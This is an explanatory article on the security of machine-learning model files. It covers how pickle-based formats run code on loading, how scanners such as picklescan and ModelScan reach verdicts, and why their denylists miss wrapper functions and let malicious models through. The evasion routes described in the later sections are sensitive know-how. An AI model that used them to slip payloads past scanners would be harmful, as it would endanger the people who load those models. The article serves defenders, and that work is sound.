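# Model scanners as a security control: what they detect, how they are evaded, and how to manage false alarms and exceptions

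## Why loading a model file can run code

A model scanner checks a machine-learning model file for instructions that could do harm before anyone opens it. Most of the file consists of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Several common formats also store instructions for rebuilding the model, and the software that opens the file runs them. Whoever writes such a file can therefore run code of their choice on any computer that loads it.

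Training a model from scratch is expensive, so engineers reuse models that others have trained, which they download from model hubs, public sites for sharing models. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) report in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, hosts over 2.1 million models. Engineers open a downloaded file with a loader, the library code that turns the file back into a working model. In PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, the loader is a function named `torch.load`.

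Saving a model turns an object in a program's memory into a sequence of bytes that another program can use to rebuild it. A simple format like JSON stores plain values such as numbers, text and lists. Python, the main language of machine learning, has a built-in format called pickle that can save almost any Python object. A pickle file records the steps for rebuilding the object, so it is a small program that runs when someone loads it.

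### The pickle machine

The interpreter for these programs is called the pickle machine. The *"Executable documentation" for the pickle module*, a long set of comments in Python's source code, describes a very simple machine. It reads the file as a sequence of instructions called opcodes and executes each one once, in order, until it reaches the STOP opcode. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It keeps objects on a stack, where opcodes add and remove them, and in a memo, a numbered store for objects that the program may need again. The result is whatever is on top of the stack when the machine reaches STOP.

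Suppose a program saves an ordered dictionary, a Python object that pairs names with values and keeps them in order. This one has a single entry, which pairs the word "layers" with the number 12. In version 2 of the format the file is 50 bytes long. Python's `pickletools` module can list the opcodes without executing them, and programmers call such a listing a disassembly. Here it is, with the effect of each line added:

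| Position | Opcode and argument | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO 2 | Notes the version of the format | empty |
| 2 | GLOBAL 'collections OrderedDict' | Imports the module `collections`, fetches the class `OrderedDict` from it and puts it on the stack | the class |
| 27 | BINPUT 0 | Copies the top object into memo slot 0 | the class |
| 29 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Puts an empty list of arguments on the stack | the class, no arguments |
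| 30 | REDUCE | Takes both off, calls the class with those arguments, puts back what the call returns | an empty ordered dictionary |
| 31 | BINPUT 1 | Copies the dictionary into memo slot 1 | the dictionary |
| 33 | BINUNICODE 'layers' | Puts the text on the stack | the dictionary, 'layers' |
| 44 | BINPUT 2 | Copies the text into memo slot 2 | the dictionary, 'layers' |
| 46 | BININT1 12 | Puts the number on the stack | the dictionary, 'layers', 12 |
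| 48 | SETITEM | Takes off the name and the value and stores them in the dictionary | the dictionary, now with its entry |
| 49 | STOP | Ends the program and returns the top object | empty |

The GLOBAL and REDUCE lines matter most for security. GLOBAL contains the name of a module and the name of an object inside it, and the machine fetches that object. A class or function that a file names in this way is called an import. REDUCE then calls it. In this file the call produces an empty dictionary, but the two opcodes are not limited to dictionaries. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, unpickling will by default import any class or function that it finds in the data. A malicious file can have the same structure as this harmless one, but with the name of a function that runs operating-system commands in place of `OrderedDict`. The harmful part of such a file is called its payload.

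The file need not contain any of the code it runs. Pickle saves functions and classes only by name, and their modules must already exist on the loading computer, so an attacker can rely entirely on functions in the victim's Python installation. A search for suspicious code inside the file may then find nothing, which leaves the names of the imports as the main evidence. REDUCE makes its call during loading, so checking the finished object is too late to prevent the call.

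However, a call alone doesn't prove that a pickle is malicious. Some pickles need no calls. For example, the disassembly of the pair (1, 2) in Python's *pickletools* documentation has six opcodes and no imports. But older versions of the format have no opcode for raw bytes, so even the three-byte value "abc" requires importing and calling a standard function that encodes text. Because imports and calls are common in harmless files, a scanner that flagged every one would raise many false alarms.

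Other opcodes can also import or call Python code. STACK_GLOBAL, added in version 4 of the format, works like GLOBAL but takes the two names from the stack, so anyone reading the file has to work out what is on the stack at that point. NEWOBJ creates an instance of a class. BUILD restores an object's saved state, using the class's own method for that if it has one. INST, which dates from the earliest version, fetches a class and creates an instance of it in one step.

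### Why Python works this way

Pickle has dedicated opcodes for Python's basic types, but it cannot have one for every class a programmer might write. Instead, a class can specify how to rebuild its objects by defining a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to give it. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, then calls the function with those arguments when the file is loaded.

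Loading sometimes has to run code to rebuild an object. Python's documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. An open file can't be saved, so the object saves the file's name and the current line number. When loaded, it reopens the file and reads forward to where it stopped. PyTorch stores a block of weights separately from the description of its shape, and it also runs code during loading to combine them.

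Python once tried to restrict these calls. Up to version 2.2, the unpickler would call a function only if its programmer had marked it as safe for unpickling or entered it in a central registry. In January 2003 Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), sent the language's other developers a message, *new features for 2.3?*, proposing to drop these "pseudo security features". He wrote that unpickling data from an untrusted source was "insane, and nothing can help us there". He kept the hook that lets a program restrict what the unpickler fetches, though.

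The formal proposal followed within weeks. In *PEP 307*, Van Rossum and Peters (2003) argued that the checks gave "a false sense of security" because nobody had done the extensive audit that would prove them sound, and bugs in the existing code made them easy to bypass. They thought it better to know that a protocol is insecure than to trust one that nobody has thoroughly checked. Python 2.3 replaced the checks with a warning. According to comments in the source code, no use case justified the effort of a proper analysis.

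Model hubs later gave people a reason to load pickle files from strangers, long after the format's maintainers had left safety to users. Python can't easily remove pickle's ability to run code now, because the meaning of an opcode never changes and each new version of the pickle machine must read every older file. The documentation still tells users to unpickle only data they trust and suggests signing files to reveal tampering, but neither measure helps someone who wants to try a stranger's model.

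### Which formats carry the risk

Digregorio and colleagues distinguish code-based model formats such as pickle, which serialise program objects directly, from data-based formats, which describe the model's structure in a neutral notation such as JSON. The table below draws mainly on their review of five popular frameworks.

| Format | What the file holds | Can loading run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (.pkl) | Opcodes that rebuild an object | Yes, by design |
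| PyTorch archive (.pt, .pth, often .bin) | A ZIP archive with a pickle inside and the weights beside it | Yes with an unrestricted loader; since version 2.6 the default loader refuses imports that are not on its list |
| joblib (.joblib) | A pickle-based format, common with the scikit-learn library | Yes, by design |
| Keras (.keras) | A ZIP archive with a JSON description and the weights | Yes with "safe mode" off; safe mode, the default, is meant to prevent it |
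| Keras, older files (.h5) | Description and weights in the HDF5 format | Yes |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of computations, the weights and optional extra files | Yes, though the known abuses concern running the model |
| ONNX (.onnx) | A graph limited to predefined operations, and the weights | Not by design |
| GGUF (.gguf) | Weights and descriptive metadata, mostly for language models | Not by design |
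| safetensors (.safetensors) | Weights and a short header | No |

Only a small part of the file in the PyTorch row is dangerous. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that the archive keeps the weights in separate files and that only one member, `data.pkl`, is a pickle. PyTorch recommends saving a model's "state dict", an ordered dictionary of its weights, so an ordinary PyTorch file contains nearly the same opcodes as those shown above.

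Researchers disagree about how risky SavedModel is. Digregorio and colleagues class it among the formats that allow arbitrary code execution by design. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, instead group it with ONNX as a format whose operations an attacker could abuse in specific settings, and they know of no real attacks. The disagreement is partly about whether one means loading the model or using it. A SavedModel file contains a graph that runs when somebody uses the model, and the published abuses, which read files or open network connections, happen at that stage.

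Even a data-based format such as Keras's can let a model file run code. A Keras model may contain a Lambda layer, which wraps Python code, and safe mode is meant to keep that code from loading. But Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in model-sharing methods advertised as secure. Each let a model file run arbitrary code, and some bypassed safe mode. A "no" or "not by design" in the table therefore describes only the format, and a program that reads it may still have a flaw that lets a file run code.

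Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, avoids most of this risk because it stores little besides weight values. It has passed independent security audits. However, the recipient must already have the code that defines the model, whereas a pickle can restore a complete object in one call if the libraries it names are installed.

### How common pickle remains

Kellas and colleagues measured the model formats on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories (the folders that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last measurement, in March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained a pickle model. Earlier studies found 41% to 55%.

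Repositories that offered only pickle files drew more than 400 million downloads a month. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions drew another 1.7 billion, but that figure is a weaker measure of exposure because a repository's download count does not show which files the user opened. Converting a model to safetensors often leaves the old pickle file in place for older software.

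The survey judged formats by file extension and counted every .bin file as a pickle, so the shares are estimates. Monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising two and a half years after safetensors appeared, and the counting method is less likely to explain that trend. Kellas and colleagues attributed it to PyTorch users' habits and the difficulty of converting models between formats, and they expected the risk to last for some years. The share may well have changed since March 2025.

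### Scanners, gates and their errors

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware and checks pickle files for suspicious imports. Kaggle, another large hub, does not publicly document any such scanning. A scanner by itself only reports what it finds. Hugging Face, for example, shows the warning beside the file and lets the person downloading it decide what to do. An organisation that wants consistent decisions can build the scanner into a gate, an automated check that a model must pass before anyone may store, deploy or load it. Some companies already fetch models through an internal mirror of the hub, which is a good place for the gate.

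A false negative is a malicious file that the scanner passes. Its payload then runs with whatever access the loading program has, while the computer's owner believes somebody has checked the file. A false positive is a harmless file that the scanner flags. It does no direct damage, but it takes up a reviewer's time, and frequent false positives give people a reason to switch the check off.

One model that Hugging Face's scanner flags for suspicious imports picks out names of people and places in English text. It was built with a library called flair and has been downloaded over a million times. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues reviewed its operations by hand and then read flair's source code to confirm that the library needs them, which is more work than all but a few people who download a model will do.

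## How picklescan and ModelScan reach a verdict

The two best-known open-source scanners, picklescan and ModelScan, classify a pickle file by the imports it names, without loading it. Matthieu Maitre wrote picklescan, and Hugging Face, which already had a similar internal tool, contributed to it. Protect AI, a machine learning security company, later built ModelScan on the same idea and added support for other formats.

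### One file through picklescan

PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the picklescan page in Python's package index, has as its example a model that somebody uploaded to Hugging Face under the name `totally-harmless-model`. When a program loads the model, the file calls `eval`, a built-in Python function that runs text as code. This is the route from the file to the alarm:

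| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose files | The model's name on Hugging Face | The files to examine, here `pytorch_model.bin` |
| Identify the type | The file's name and contents | A way of reading it, here as a PyTorch ZIP archive |
| Unpack | The archive | The pickle inside it, `archive/data.pkl` |
| Disassemble | The bytes of the pickle | A list of opcodes with their arguments and positions |
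| Extract the imports | The opcodes | Pairs of module and name, including `__builtin__` and `eval` |
| Compare with the lists | The pairs | A rating for each pair, here "dangerous" for `eval` |
| Report | The ratings | A line for each dangerous import, a summary and an exit code |

The scan can also start from a local file, a folder or a web address. For a folder, users can set patterns that include or exclude files by path. Exclusions override inclusions, and picklescan never enters an excluded folder. Anyone relying on a clean result should know which patterns were used. One example on the PyPI page scans only files ending in `.pkl`, which would skip the `pytorch_model.bin` in the table.

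The scanner determines which bytes to search by identifying the file's type and unpacking the archive. For a PyTorch archive, picklescan opens the ZIP and extracts the pickle. This works only if picklescan interprets the file exactly as PyTorch would, a condition that the software-security company JFrog stresses in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). If the two programs interpret the file's type or structure differently, picklescan may search the wrong bytes or stop with an error.

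To disassemble a pickle, picklescan uses `genops`, a function in the `pickletools` module that returns opcodes one at a time. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub can safely examine an untrusted pickle this way because `genops` doesn't execute the opcodes.

The scanner can easily extract imports from GLOBAL and INST because the opcode's argument contains both the module and the name. For STACK_GLOBAL, it has to find the two among the earlier opcodes, since `genops` doesn't keep a stack. Once it has the imports, it ignores the rest of the program, including the arguments that the file would pass to each function.

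Picklescan then compares the names with a denylist and a list of imports known to be harmless, such as the `OrderedDict` found in ordinary PyTorch files. It rates imports on the denylist "dangerous" and imports on neither list "suspicious". Only dangerous imports count as findings, so a suspicious import alone does not make a file fail. Hugging Face shows the imports beside each pickle and highlights any that look suspicious. It says that it maintains its own lists on a best-effort basis and does not audit Python packages for safety.

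For the example model, picklescan prints the location of the pickle inside the archive, followed by `global import '__builtin__ eval' FOUND`. Picklescan calls an import a "global", and `__builtin__` is an old name for Python's module of built-in functions. The summary counts one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous global. The output shows which function the file imports and where, but not the text it would pass to `eval`.

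### What ModelScan adds

ModelScan checks pickles in much the same way as picklescan. According to Protect AI's documentation, it reads a file one byte at a time, like a string, and looks for signatures of unsafe code. In a pickle, those signatures are the names of imports, which ModelScan compares with its own denylist. It also covers the versions of pickle that the joblib, dill and cloudpickle libraries write.

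The larger difference is that ModelScan reads Keras files, both the older H5 format and the newer `.keras`, and TensorFlow's SavedModel. These formats don't rely on pickle's opcodes, so ModelScan checks for other signs of danger. It checks Keras files for Lambda layers, which can contain Python code, and SavedModel graphs for operations that reach outside the model. Protect AI shows the report for a model with two such operations, ReadFile and WriteFile, which would let an attacker read the victim's cloud credentials and write them somewhere else.

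A plain installation of ModelScan can't scan H5 or TensorFlow files. Those scanners need extra packages, which the user has to request during installation. An organisation that chose ModelScan for its wider coverage should therefore scan a known bad file in each format before relying on the tool.

ModelScan rates the severity of each finding as LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. Protect AI's documentation doesn't define these levels. It leaves the decision to the user and notes that data scientists sometimes embed code in a model to make their work reproducible. A company that wants to block models only for CRITICAL findings first has to find out which findings ModelScan rates lower.

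ModelScan can generate a settings file for the user to edit. The file records which scanners are active, which functions belong to each severity level, and whether the report is text on the screen, JSON for other programs, or a custom format. Because a change to this file can remove a function from the denylist, the people who control the gate should also control the file.

### When the scan itself fails

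Both tools end by returning a number, the exit code, which tells an automated gate how the scan went.

| What happened | picklescan | ModelScan |
|---|---|---|
| The scan finished and found nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The scan found something dangerous | 1 | 1 |
| The scan failed | 2 | 2 |
| ModelScan received no file it supports | no separate code | 3 |
| The user gave invalid or incomplete options | no separate code | 4 |

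Most build systems stop when a program returns anything other than 0, which blocks the model in every row but the first. A gate that blocks only on code 1 fails open, meaning it lets a file through when the scan itself breaks down. ModelScan returns code 3 only when it finds no supported files at all, so scanning a folder with one readable model and ten unreadable ones can still return 0. The `--show-skipped` option lists the files ModelScan skipped.

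Programs that call the scanners as Python libraries get no exit code. Picklescan's result has an error field separate from its count of infected files, and JFrog's test script checks that field before the count. Protect AI's sample program for ModelScan checks only the list of issues. A developer who copies it should add a check for errors and skipped files, because the list may also be empty when a scan did not finish.

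Unfinished scans can be common. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran ModelScan 0.8.6 on 145 groups of synthetic pickle and PyTorch files. It finished analysing 67 groups and left 78 without a verdict: 48 malicious, 20 harmless and 10 deliberately malformed. The time limit was 60 seconds, but 95% of the runs took about 16 seconds or less, so timeouts can't explain most of the missing verdicts. Because the test files were artificial, the results don't show how often scans would go unfinished in a real collection of models. A gate that treated "no finding" as "clean" would have let through the 48 malicious groups that had no verdict.

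In their scoring, Lan and colleagues separated clean results from incomplete analyses, scanner errors and unsupported formats. A gate's log can use the same categories, so that anyone who later asks why a model got through can see whether the scanner examined it.

### Current versions and upkeep

The current version of picklescan on PyPI is 1.0.4. In September 2025, when the project was at version 0.0.31, its maintainers fixed three flaws that JFrog had reported about two months earlier. An organisation that installed picklescan before the fix and never updated it still has those flaws in its scanner.

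ModelScan has remained open source and has had small updates since Palo Alto Networks, a large network-security company, bought its developer, Protect AI, in 2025. TrustThink's *ModelScan* (2026), an entry in a third-party catalogue, listed the project as active in January 2026, with version 0.8.7 of September 2025 as the latest. The current version is 0.8.8. The documentation still has Protect AI's name on it and refers companies with larger needs to Guardian, Protect AI's paid scanner. It lists support for Python 3.9 to 3.12, but not 3.13, which came out in October 2024. ModelScan is still maintained, but there is no sign that Palo Alto Networks is investing much in it.

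Palo Alto Networks also sells a model scanner under its own name. According to the company's *Understanding Model Security Rules*, the scanner first identifies the model's type and then chooses suitable deeper scans. *Scanning Models*, also from Palo Alto Networks, explains that customers can make each rule blocking or non-blocking. A model fails if it violates a blocking rule, but the scanner only records violations of non-blocking rules. An organisation that uses the free scanners has to write this pass-or-fail logic itself.

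### How Hugging Face combines several scanners

Besides picklescan, Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file, and each commit, or saved set of changes, starts a new scan. It added Guardian in October 2024, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, and it added JFrog's scanner in March 2025. In October 2025 it added results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and the file's page links to the full public report.

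These scanners overlap, so two warnings about one file may come from the same list of forbidden functions. VirusTotal announced that it was adding support for picklescan and ModelScan, and ClamAV supplies results both to VirusTotal and directly to Hugging Face.

Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, now says that ClamAV can detect malicious code in common model formats such as `.pt` and `.pkl`. Hugging Face's documentation still describes it as a general antivirus that does not cover pickle exploits.

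The hub's overall label for a file is the most severe result that any scanner returns. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a set of exploits and harmless models, with Hugging Face's permission, to see how this works in practice. They did so before VirusTotal joined. Some of their results:

| Test file | picklescan | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit of a published flaw | not a pickle | no issue | unsafe | no issue | Unsafe |
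| Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer (`.keras`) | not a pickle | no issue | no issue | unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras model with a Lambda layer that does nothing | not a pickle | no issue | suspicious | unsafe | Unsafe |
| Second Keras exploit | not a pickle | no issue | suspicious | stuck in the queue | none |
| Two Skops exploits | not a pickle | no issue | no issue | not a model | Safe |

The rule works as intended in the first two rows, where one scanner misses the exploit, another catches it, and the visitor sees a warning. The third row shows the drawback of the rule, which is that a single false alarm is enough to mark a harmless model as unsafe, and each additional scanner adds false alarms of its own.

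The last row is more worrying because the combined label was "Safe" even though none of the four results reflected a real examination of the file. None of the scanners supported Skops, a format for scikit-learn models that Hugging Face itself introduced as a secure alternative to pickle. Picklescan and JFrog returned results that hinted at this, but the rule has no way to mark a file as unexamined. This matters because scanning reassures people. In the same study, 39 of the 53 respondents who had loaded or shared models said that a hub with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable about loading one.

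A missing label doesn't mean a file is safe either. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may be waiting for a scan or being scanned, or its scan may have ended in an error. Uploading the file again didn't help in the case in the table's fourth row. A company that mirrors models from the hub should hold such files back until a scan finishes, and preferably run its own scan.

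### Reading the embedded code

A list of imports can show that a file uses a function, but not what for. JFrog's scanner tries to determine the purpose as well. According to JFrog (2025), it extracts any code it finds in the file, decompiles it into readable Python, converts the result to a standard form and examines how the code uses each function. This is a kind of data-flow analysis, which follows values through a program to see where they end up.

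`getattr` is a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name. A malicious file can use it to get a function that runs operating-system commands, while a model that detects objects in images may use it to fetch its own `forward` method, which computes the prediction. A scanner that checks only imports finds `getattr` in both files and has to flag both or neither. JFrog's analysis also checks the arguments passed to `getattr`, and on that basis it cleared a harmless test model that other scanners on Hugging Face had marked as unsafe.

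Keras Lambda layers have the same problem, since their code is stored in compiled form and many scanners check only whether a Lambda layer is present. In an example from JFrog, other scanners rated a model only as suspicious, although its decompiled layer contained a command to open the Windows calculator, a common stand-in for a real payload.

These examples come from a vendor that sells the method, and the independent test by Digregorio and colleagues had less favorable results. JFrog's scanner caught the malicious Lambda layers, but it also rated the layer that did nothing as unsafe, and its report referred to malicious code that wasn't there. Extracting the code gives a scanner better evidence, but the scanner can still misjudge that evidence, and outsiders can't inspect the rules of a commercial product.

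JFrog applies the method in two stages, as its *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains. It first identifies models that run code during loading, then decides whether that code is malicious. JFrog warns customers that its verdict can be stricter or more lenient than Hugging Face's label.

### Loading the model and watching it

A dynamic scanner runs the file. ModelTracer, a research tool, loads the model with the ordinary Python or PyTorch function and records what happens. It watches for system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system. According to Kellas and colleagues, it raises an alarm at four of them: `execve`, which starts a program; `socket` and `connect`, which set up network connections; and `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions.

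This avoids some weaknesses of reading imports, because even a disguised payload needs the operating system's help to contact a server or start a program. But ModelTracer still depends on a denylist, of actions instead of names, and Kellas and colleagues attributed its missed detections to how short that list is. During loading, ModelTracer won't detect a payload that does its damage with system calls outside the list or that waits until somebody uses the model.

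Harmless software makes system calls as well. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) examines one model that ModelTracer flagged because a `socket` call occurred during loading. Loading the model imported a chain of libraries, and one of these, not the model itself, made the call to test the network. Fickling, a static scanner from the security firm Trail of Bits, flagged the same model for an unrelated reason, its use of the popular `transformers` library, which is not part of standard Python.

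Dynamic scanning is also more work to run. Malicious files execute during the scan, so it needs an isolated computer with no credentials or data worth stealing. That computer must also have the libraries the model names, or loading will stop before the payload runs. A static scanner needs neither the isolation nor the libraries, which helps explain why hubs with millions of files start with static scans.

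*DITTO* (2026) describes a newer design that tries to get the benefits of both. The scanner lets the real framework open the model file and find the pickles inside it, but intercepts each pickle before the framework executes it. An emulator then imitates the pickle machine's steps without carrying out the dangerous ones, and a second component evaluates the resulting record of operations. Since the framework does the unpacking, the scanner should find the same pickles as the loader. The drawback is that the framework's file-handling code has to be trustworthy, because it processes the suspect file before the emulator does.

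### What the scanners do catch

Static scanners are good at detecting well-known dangerous functions when an ordinary file names them directly. McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, tested this with a PyTorch sentiment-analysis model. ModelScan found no issues in the original. McRee then added a command that read the Google Cloud credentials on the test computer. The altered model still produced the expected prediction, but ModelScan flagged its use of the function `system` as Critical.

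In the benchmark by Lan and colleagues, ModelScan correctly classified all 67 groups of files for which it completed its analysis, flagging the 22 malicious groups and passing the 45 harmless ones. In tests by Digregorio and colleagues, picklescan recognised a malicious pickle under several common file extensions, including `.pkl` and `.pt`, and missed it only under extensions that it did not associate with pickle.

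Kellas and colleagues examined the nine malicious models in their collection that ModelScan missed. Five used functions that were not on the denylist, three fetched a further payload while loading, and one had a structure that made ModelScan stop reading too early. None of the nine contained a denylisted name that ModelScan read but failed to flag.

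## Why a list of forbidden functions stays incomplete

ModelScan and picklescan each use a denylist of forbidden imports, and anything not on the list passes. An attacker can get past the scanner with any dangerous function that the list's author overlooked.

### How a denylist works

Each entry in picklescan's denylist names a module and either specific functions in it or an asterisk, which covers the whole module. GCVE's *GHSA-G38G-8GR9-H9XP* (2026), a security advisory in a public vulnerability database, reports about 60 entries in version 1.0.3.

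Naming individual functions makes sense for a module that harmless models also use. Python's built-in functions, for example, share a module with its basic types, so a wildcard there would flag many ordinary files. But whoever writes the list then has to find every dangerous function in the module. Before version 0.0.33, Picklescan listed only some of the functions in two modules of Python's standard library, and according to GitLab's *GHSA-84r2-jw7c-4r5q* (2025), an attacker could use others to run commands. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1785*, an advisory for a flaw fixed in the same version, suggests replacing the individual names with a wildcard.

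A list with the right entries can still fail because of how the scanner compares names. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-153* (2025) explains that picklescan looked for exact matches up to version 0.0.30, so an entry for a package did not cover its submodules. GitLab describes another entry whose form did not match the name in a malicious pickle. Picklescan reported no issues for such a file until version 1.0.4.

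Protect AI's ModelScan assigns severity levels only to functions on its list. An unlisted function gets no rating, not even LOW, so lowering the severity at which the gate blocks a model won't catch it.

Picklescan's "suspicious" rating for unknown imports doesn't make up for an incomplete list either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1790* describes how picklescan detected the import of a function that can start other programs, rated it suspicious and let the file through.

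### Three designs and what they cost

An allowlist blocks everything except the items on it. Hugging Face's version of picklescan uses both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge imports that are on neither.

| Design | What happens to an unknown import | Main cost | Effect of a gap in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | It passes | Maintainers must find the dangerous functions in every library | A malicious file gets through unnoticed |
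| Allowlist | The scanner refuses it | Users must deal with alarms about harmless models | A harmless file fails, and its user notices |
| Hybrid | The user sees it and decides | Users need time and expertise | Depends on the user's judgment |

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among their principles for protecting information in computers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* quotes their advice to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Saltzer and Schroeder traced the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, and reasoned that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, so it is safer if the system refuses access to those. Python and its libraries are a large system in this sense.

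An allowlist is practical only if harmless models need few imports. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that most pickles in the most downloaded models on Hugging Face do use the same few. The company inspected 3,000 such files to build the allowlist for its scanner, Fickling. It set four conditions for a safe import:

- It cannot run code or cause code to run, in any form.
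- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or get hold of ones already in memory.
- It cannot start another round of loading, such as opening a pickle inside the pickle, even indirectly.

The last three conditions exclude functions that are harmless alone but help an attacker reach a harmful one. In Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean files from Hugging Face, the same hub it had used to build the list. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many clean files would pass at a company whose models come from an unusual library.

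Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, are much less optimistic. They argue that no single allowlist can serve all machine-learning frameworks, because each framework needs different functions and keeps adding more. They point to PickleBall, the tool by Kellas and colleagues, which builds a separate allowlist for each library and still refuses 20.2% of harmless models. The two figures come from different tools and different files, so they don't contradict each other. An organisation that uses a handful of well-known models can expect an error rate nearer the lower figure than a hub that accepts any model can.

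An allowlist can also permit too much. Hugging Face's documentation proposes a file of permitted imports and gives an example in which one line could allow every submodule of NumPy, a popular library for numerical work. Liu and colleagues later found 34 NumPy functions that an attacker could misuse, and that line would have permitted all of them.

The hybrid gives a knowledgeable reviewer more information than a plain denylist does, but most people who download models lack that knowledge. Liu and colleagues predict a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop reading the list after seeing many harmless imports flagged. Those who do read it may learn little, because many functions an attacker can misuse have harmless-sounding names.

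### The argument, premise by premise

A maintainer can close any particular gap by adding a name. The argument that a denylist will nevertheless stay incomplete has four premises.

The first reason is that a pickle can call any function that Python can import on the loading computer, unless the user opens it with a restricted loader, which blocks imports outside its allowlist. Some libraries are almost always present. For instance, anyone who installs PyTorch also gets NumPy and the algebra library SymPy.

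Second, those libraries contain many wrapper functions, which look harmless but call a dangerous function internally. A library may need one to start a compiler or evaluate a formula that arrives as text. A malicious file can name a wrapper instead of the dangerous function, so a short denylist is not enough, even though Liu and colleagues accept that Python itself has only a few inherently dangerous functions, such as `eval`.

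A scanner checks only the names in the file. If a pickle calls a library's wrapper function, the dangerous call happens inside the library's code, and its name doesn't have to appear in the pickle. Hugging Face's documentation says that there is "always a trace" of the `eval` import, so reading the opcodes should reveal malicious use, but this is true only of files that import `eval` themselves.

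Finally, new library releases add functions, and the programmers who write them are usually not thinking about pickle scanners. GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) reports at least seven standard-library modules that could run commands or code but were missing from picklescan's list before version 1.0.4. One was new in Python 3.13, but others had been in Python for well over a decade, so the maintainers had to find old functions as well as new ones.

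The list therefore lags behind the libraries, and an attacker needs only one usable function that the maintainers missed. Even a function that can't run commands can be useful in an attack. Trail of Bits uploaded a test file to Hugging Face that used an unlisted import to fetch a different model from the internet in place of the one the user had chosen. None of the hub's scanners flagged it.

The argument is weaker if it is taken to mean that a complete list is impossible. Any fixed set of libraries contains a finite number of functions, and a maintainer could run an automatic search of each new release and add any dangerous functions it found. Liu and colleagues recommend that model hubs keep updating their scanners in this way, which they describe as the compromise the industry prefers. Regular searches would narrow the gap, but how much depends on how many wrapper functions there are and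 how reliably a search can find them. Their study offers some evidence on both.

### A search for wrapper functions

Liu and colleagues built a tool called PickleCloak to look for wrapper functions in libraries that most victims would have installed. They searched the whole standard library of Python 3.10.14 and then-current versions of NumPy, SymPy and pandas, which handles tables of data.

The tool first split the source code into functions and traced whether a value supplied by the caller could reach a dangerous call, such as `eval`, in each one. An attacker may be able to use a function that runs whatever text it receives, but not one that runs only a fixed command. Tracing ruled out an average of 78% of the functions that contained a dangerous call and left 447 candidates.

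A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then tried to write a working exploit for each candidate. PickleCloak ran each attempt and sent any error messages back so the model could try again. The researchers confirmed by hand 104 of the 108 exploits that passed the automatic test. They recovered another 16 functions from failed attempts and found 13 more by considering dangerous calls that the tool had not searched for, bringing the total to 133.

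| What the function lets a pickle do | Standard library | NumPy | SymPy | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run code or commands | 34 | 21 | 12 | 1 |
| Write files | 18 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Read files | 19 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Use the network | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reach parts of other objects | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries add up to 135 because two of the 133 functions each appear in two rows. About half of the functions can run code, so an attacker can use them to do everything else in the table. Most of the 133 are in the standard library, so an attacker can expect to find them on almost any computer with a suitable version of Python. The four in the last row do no damage themselves. They do the same job as `getattr`, which scanners forbid, and therefore let a pickle reach dangerous functions that belong to a class.

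The real number is probably higher. The researchers checked 150 candidates that the tool had discarded and found that eight were potentially exploitable. PickleCloak examines one function at a time, so it can miss a value that passes through several functions before it reaches the dangerous call. The search also covered only three libraries outside Python itself. A maintainer who ran the same search on every release would still miss some functions.

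Next, the researchers put each function into an ordinary pickle and gave it to four scanners. Picklescan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5 and Hugging Face's version of picklescan missed all or nearly all of them. Protect AI's online scanner did best, but 89% still evaded it. (The study also found model files whose pickles the scanners failed to read, which is a separate weakness.)

The researchers were looking for functions missing from the scanners' denylists, so near-total evasion was partly a result of the test's design. These percentages don't mean that scanners miss nearly all malicious models. The number of functions and the 89% are more informative, because Protect AI's commercial scanner detected only about one in nine of the functions. The test covered software from 2025. Protect AI updated its online scanner after receiving some of the findings, and picklescan has had many releases since.

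### The same flaw in one advisory after another

Denylist gaps also occur outside the laboratory. Sonatype, a software security company, reported an early case in picklescan, listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database as *CVE-2025-1716* (2025). Before version 0.0.21, picklescan's denylist omitted Python's package installer, so a malicious model could call the installer to fetch a package written by the attacker. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* explains that installing this package could then run the attacker's code.

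The package installer is one of the best-known tools in Python, and most installations include it. Its absence from the list suggests that the list began with functions known from earlier pickle attacks rather than a systematic search for functions that could do harm.

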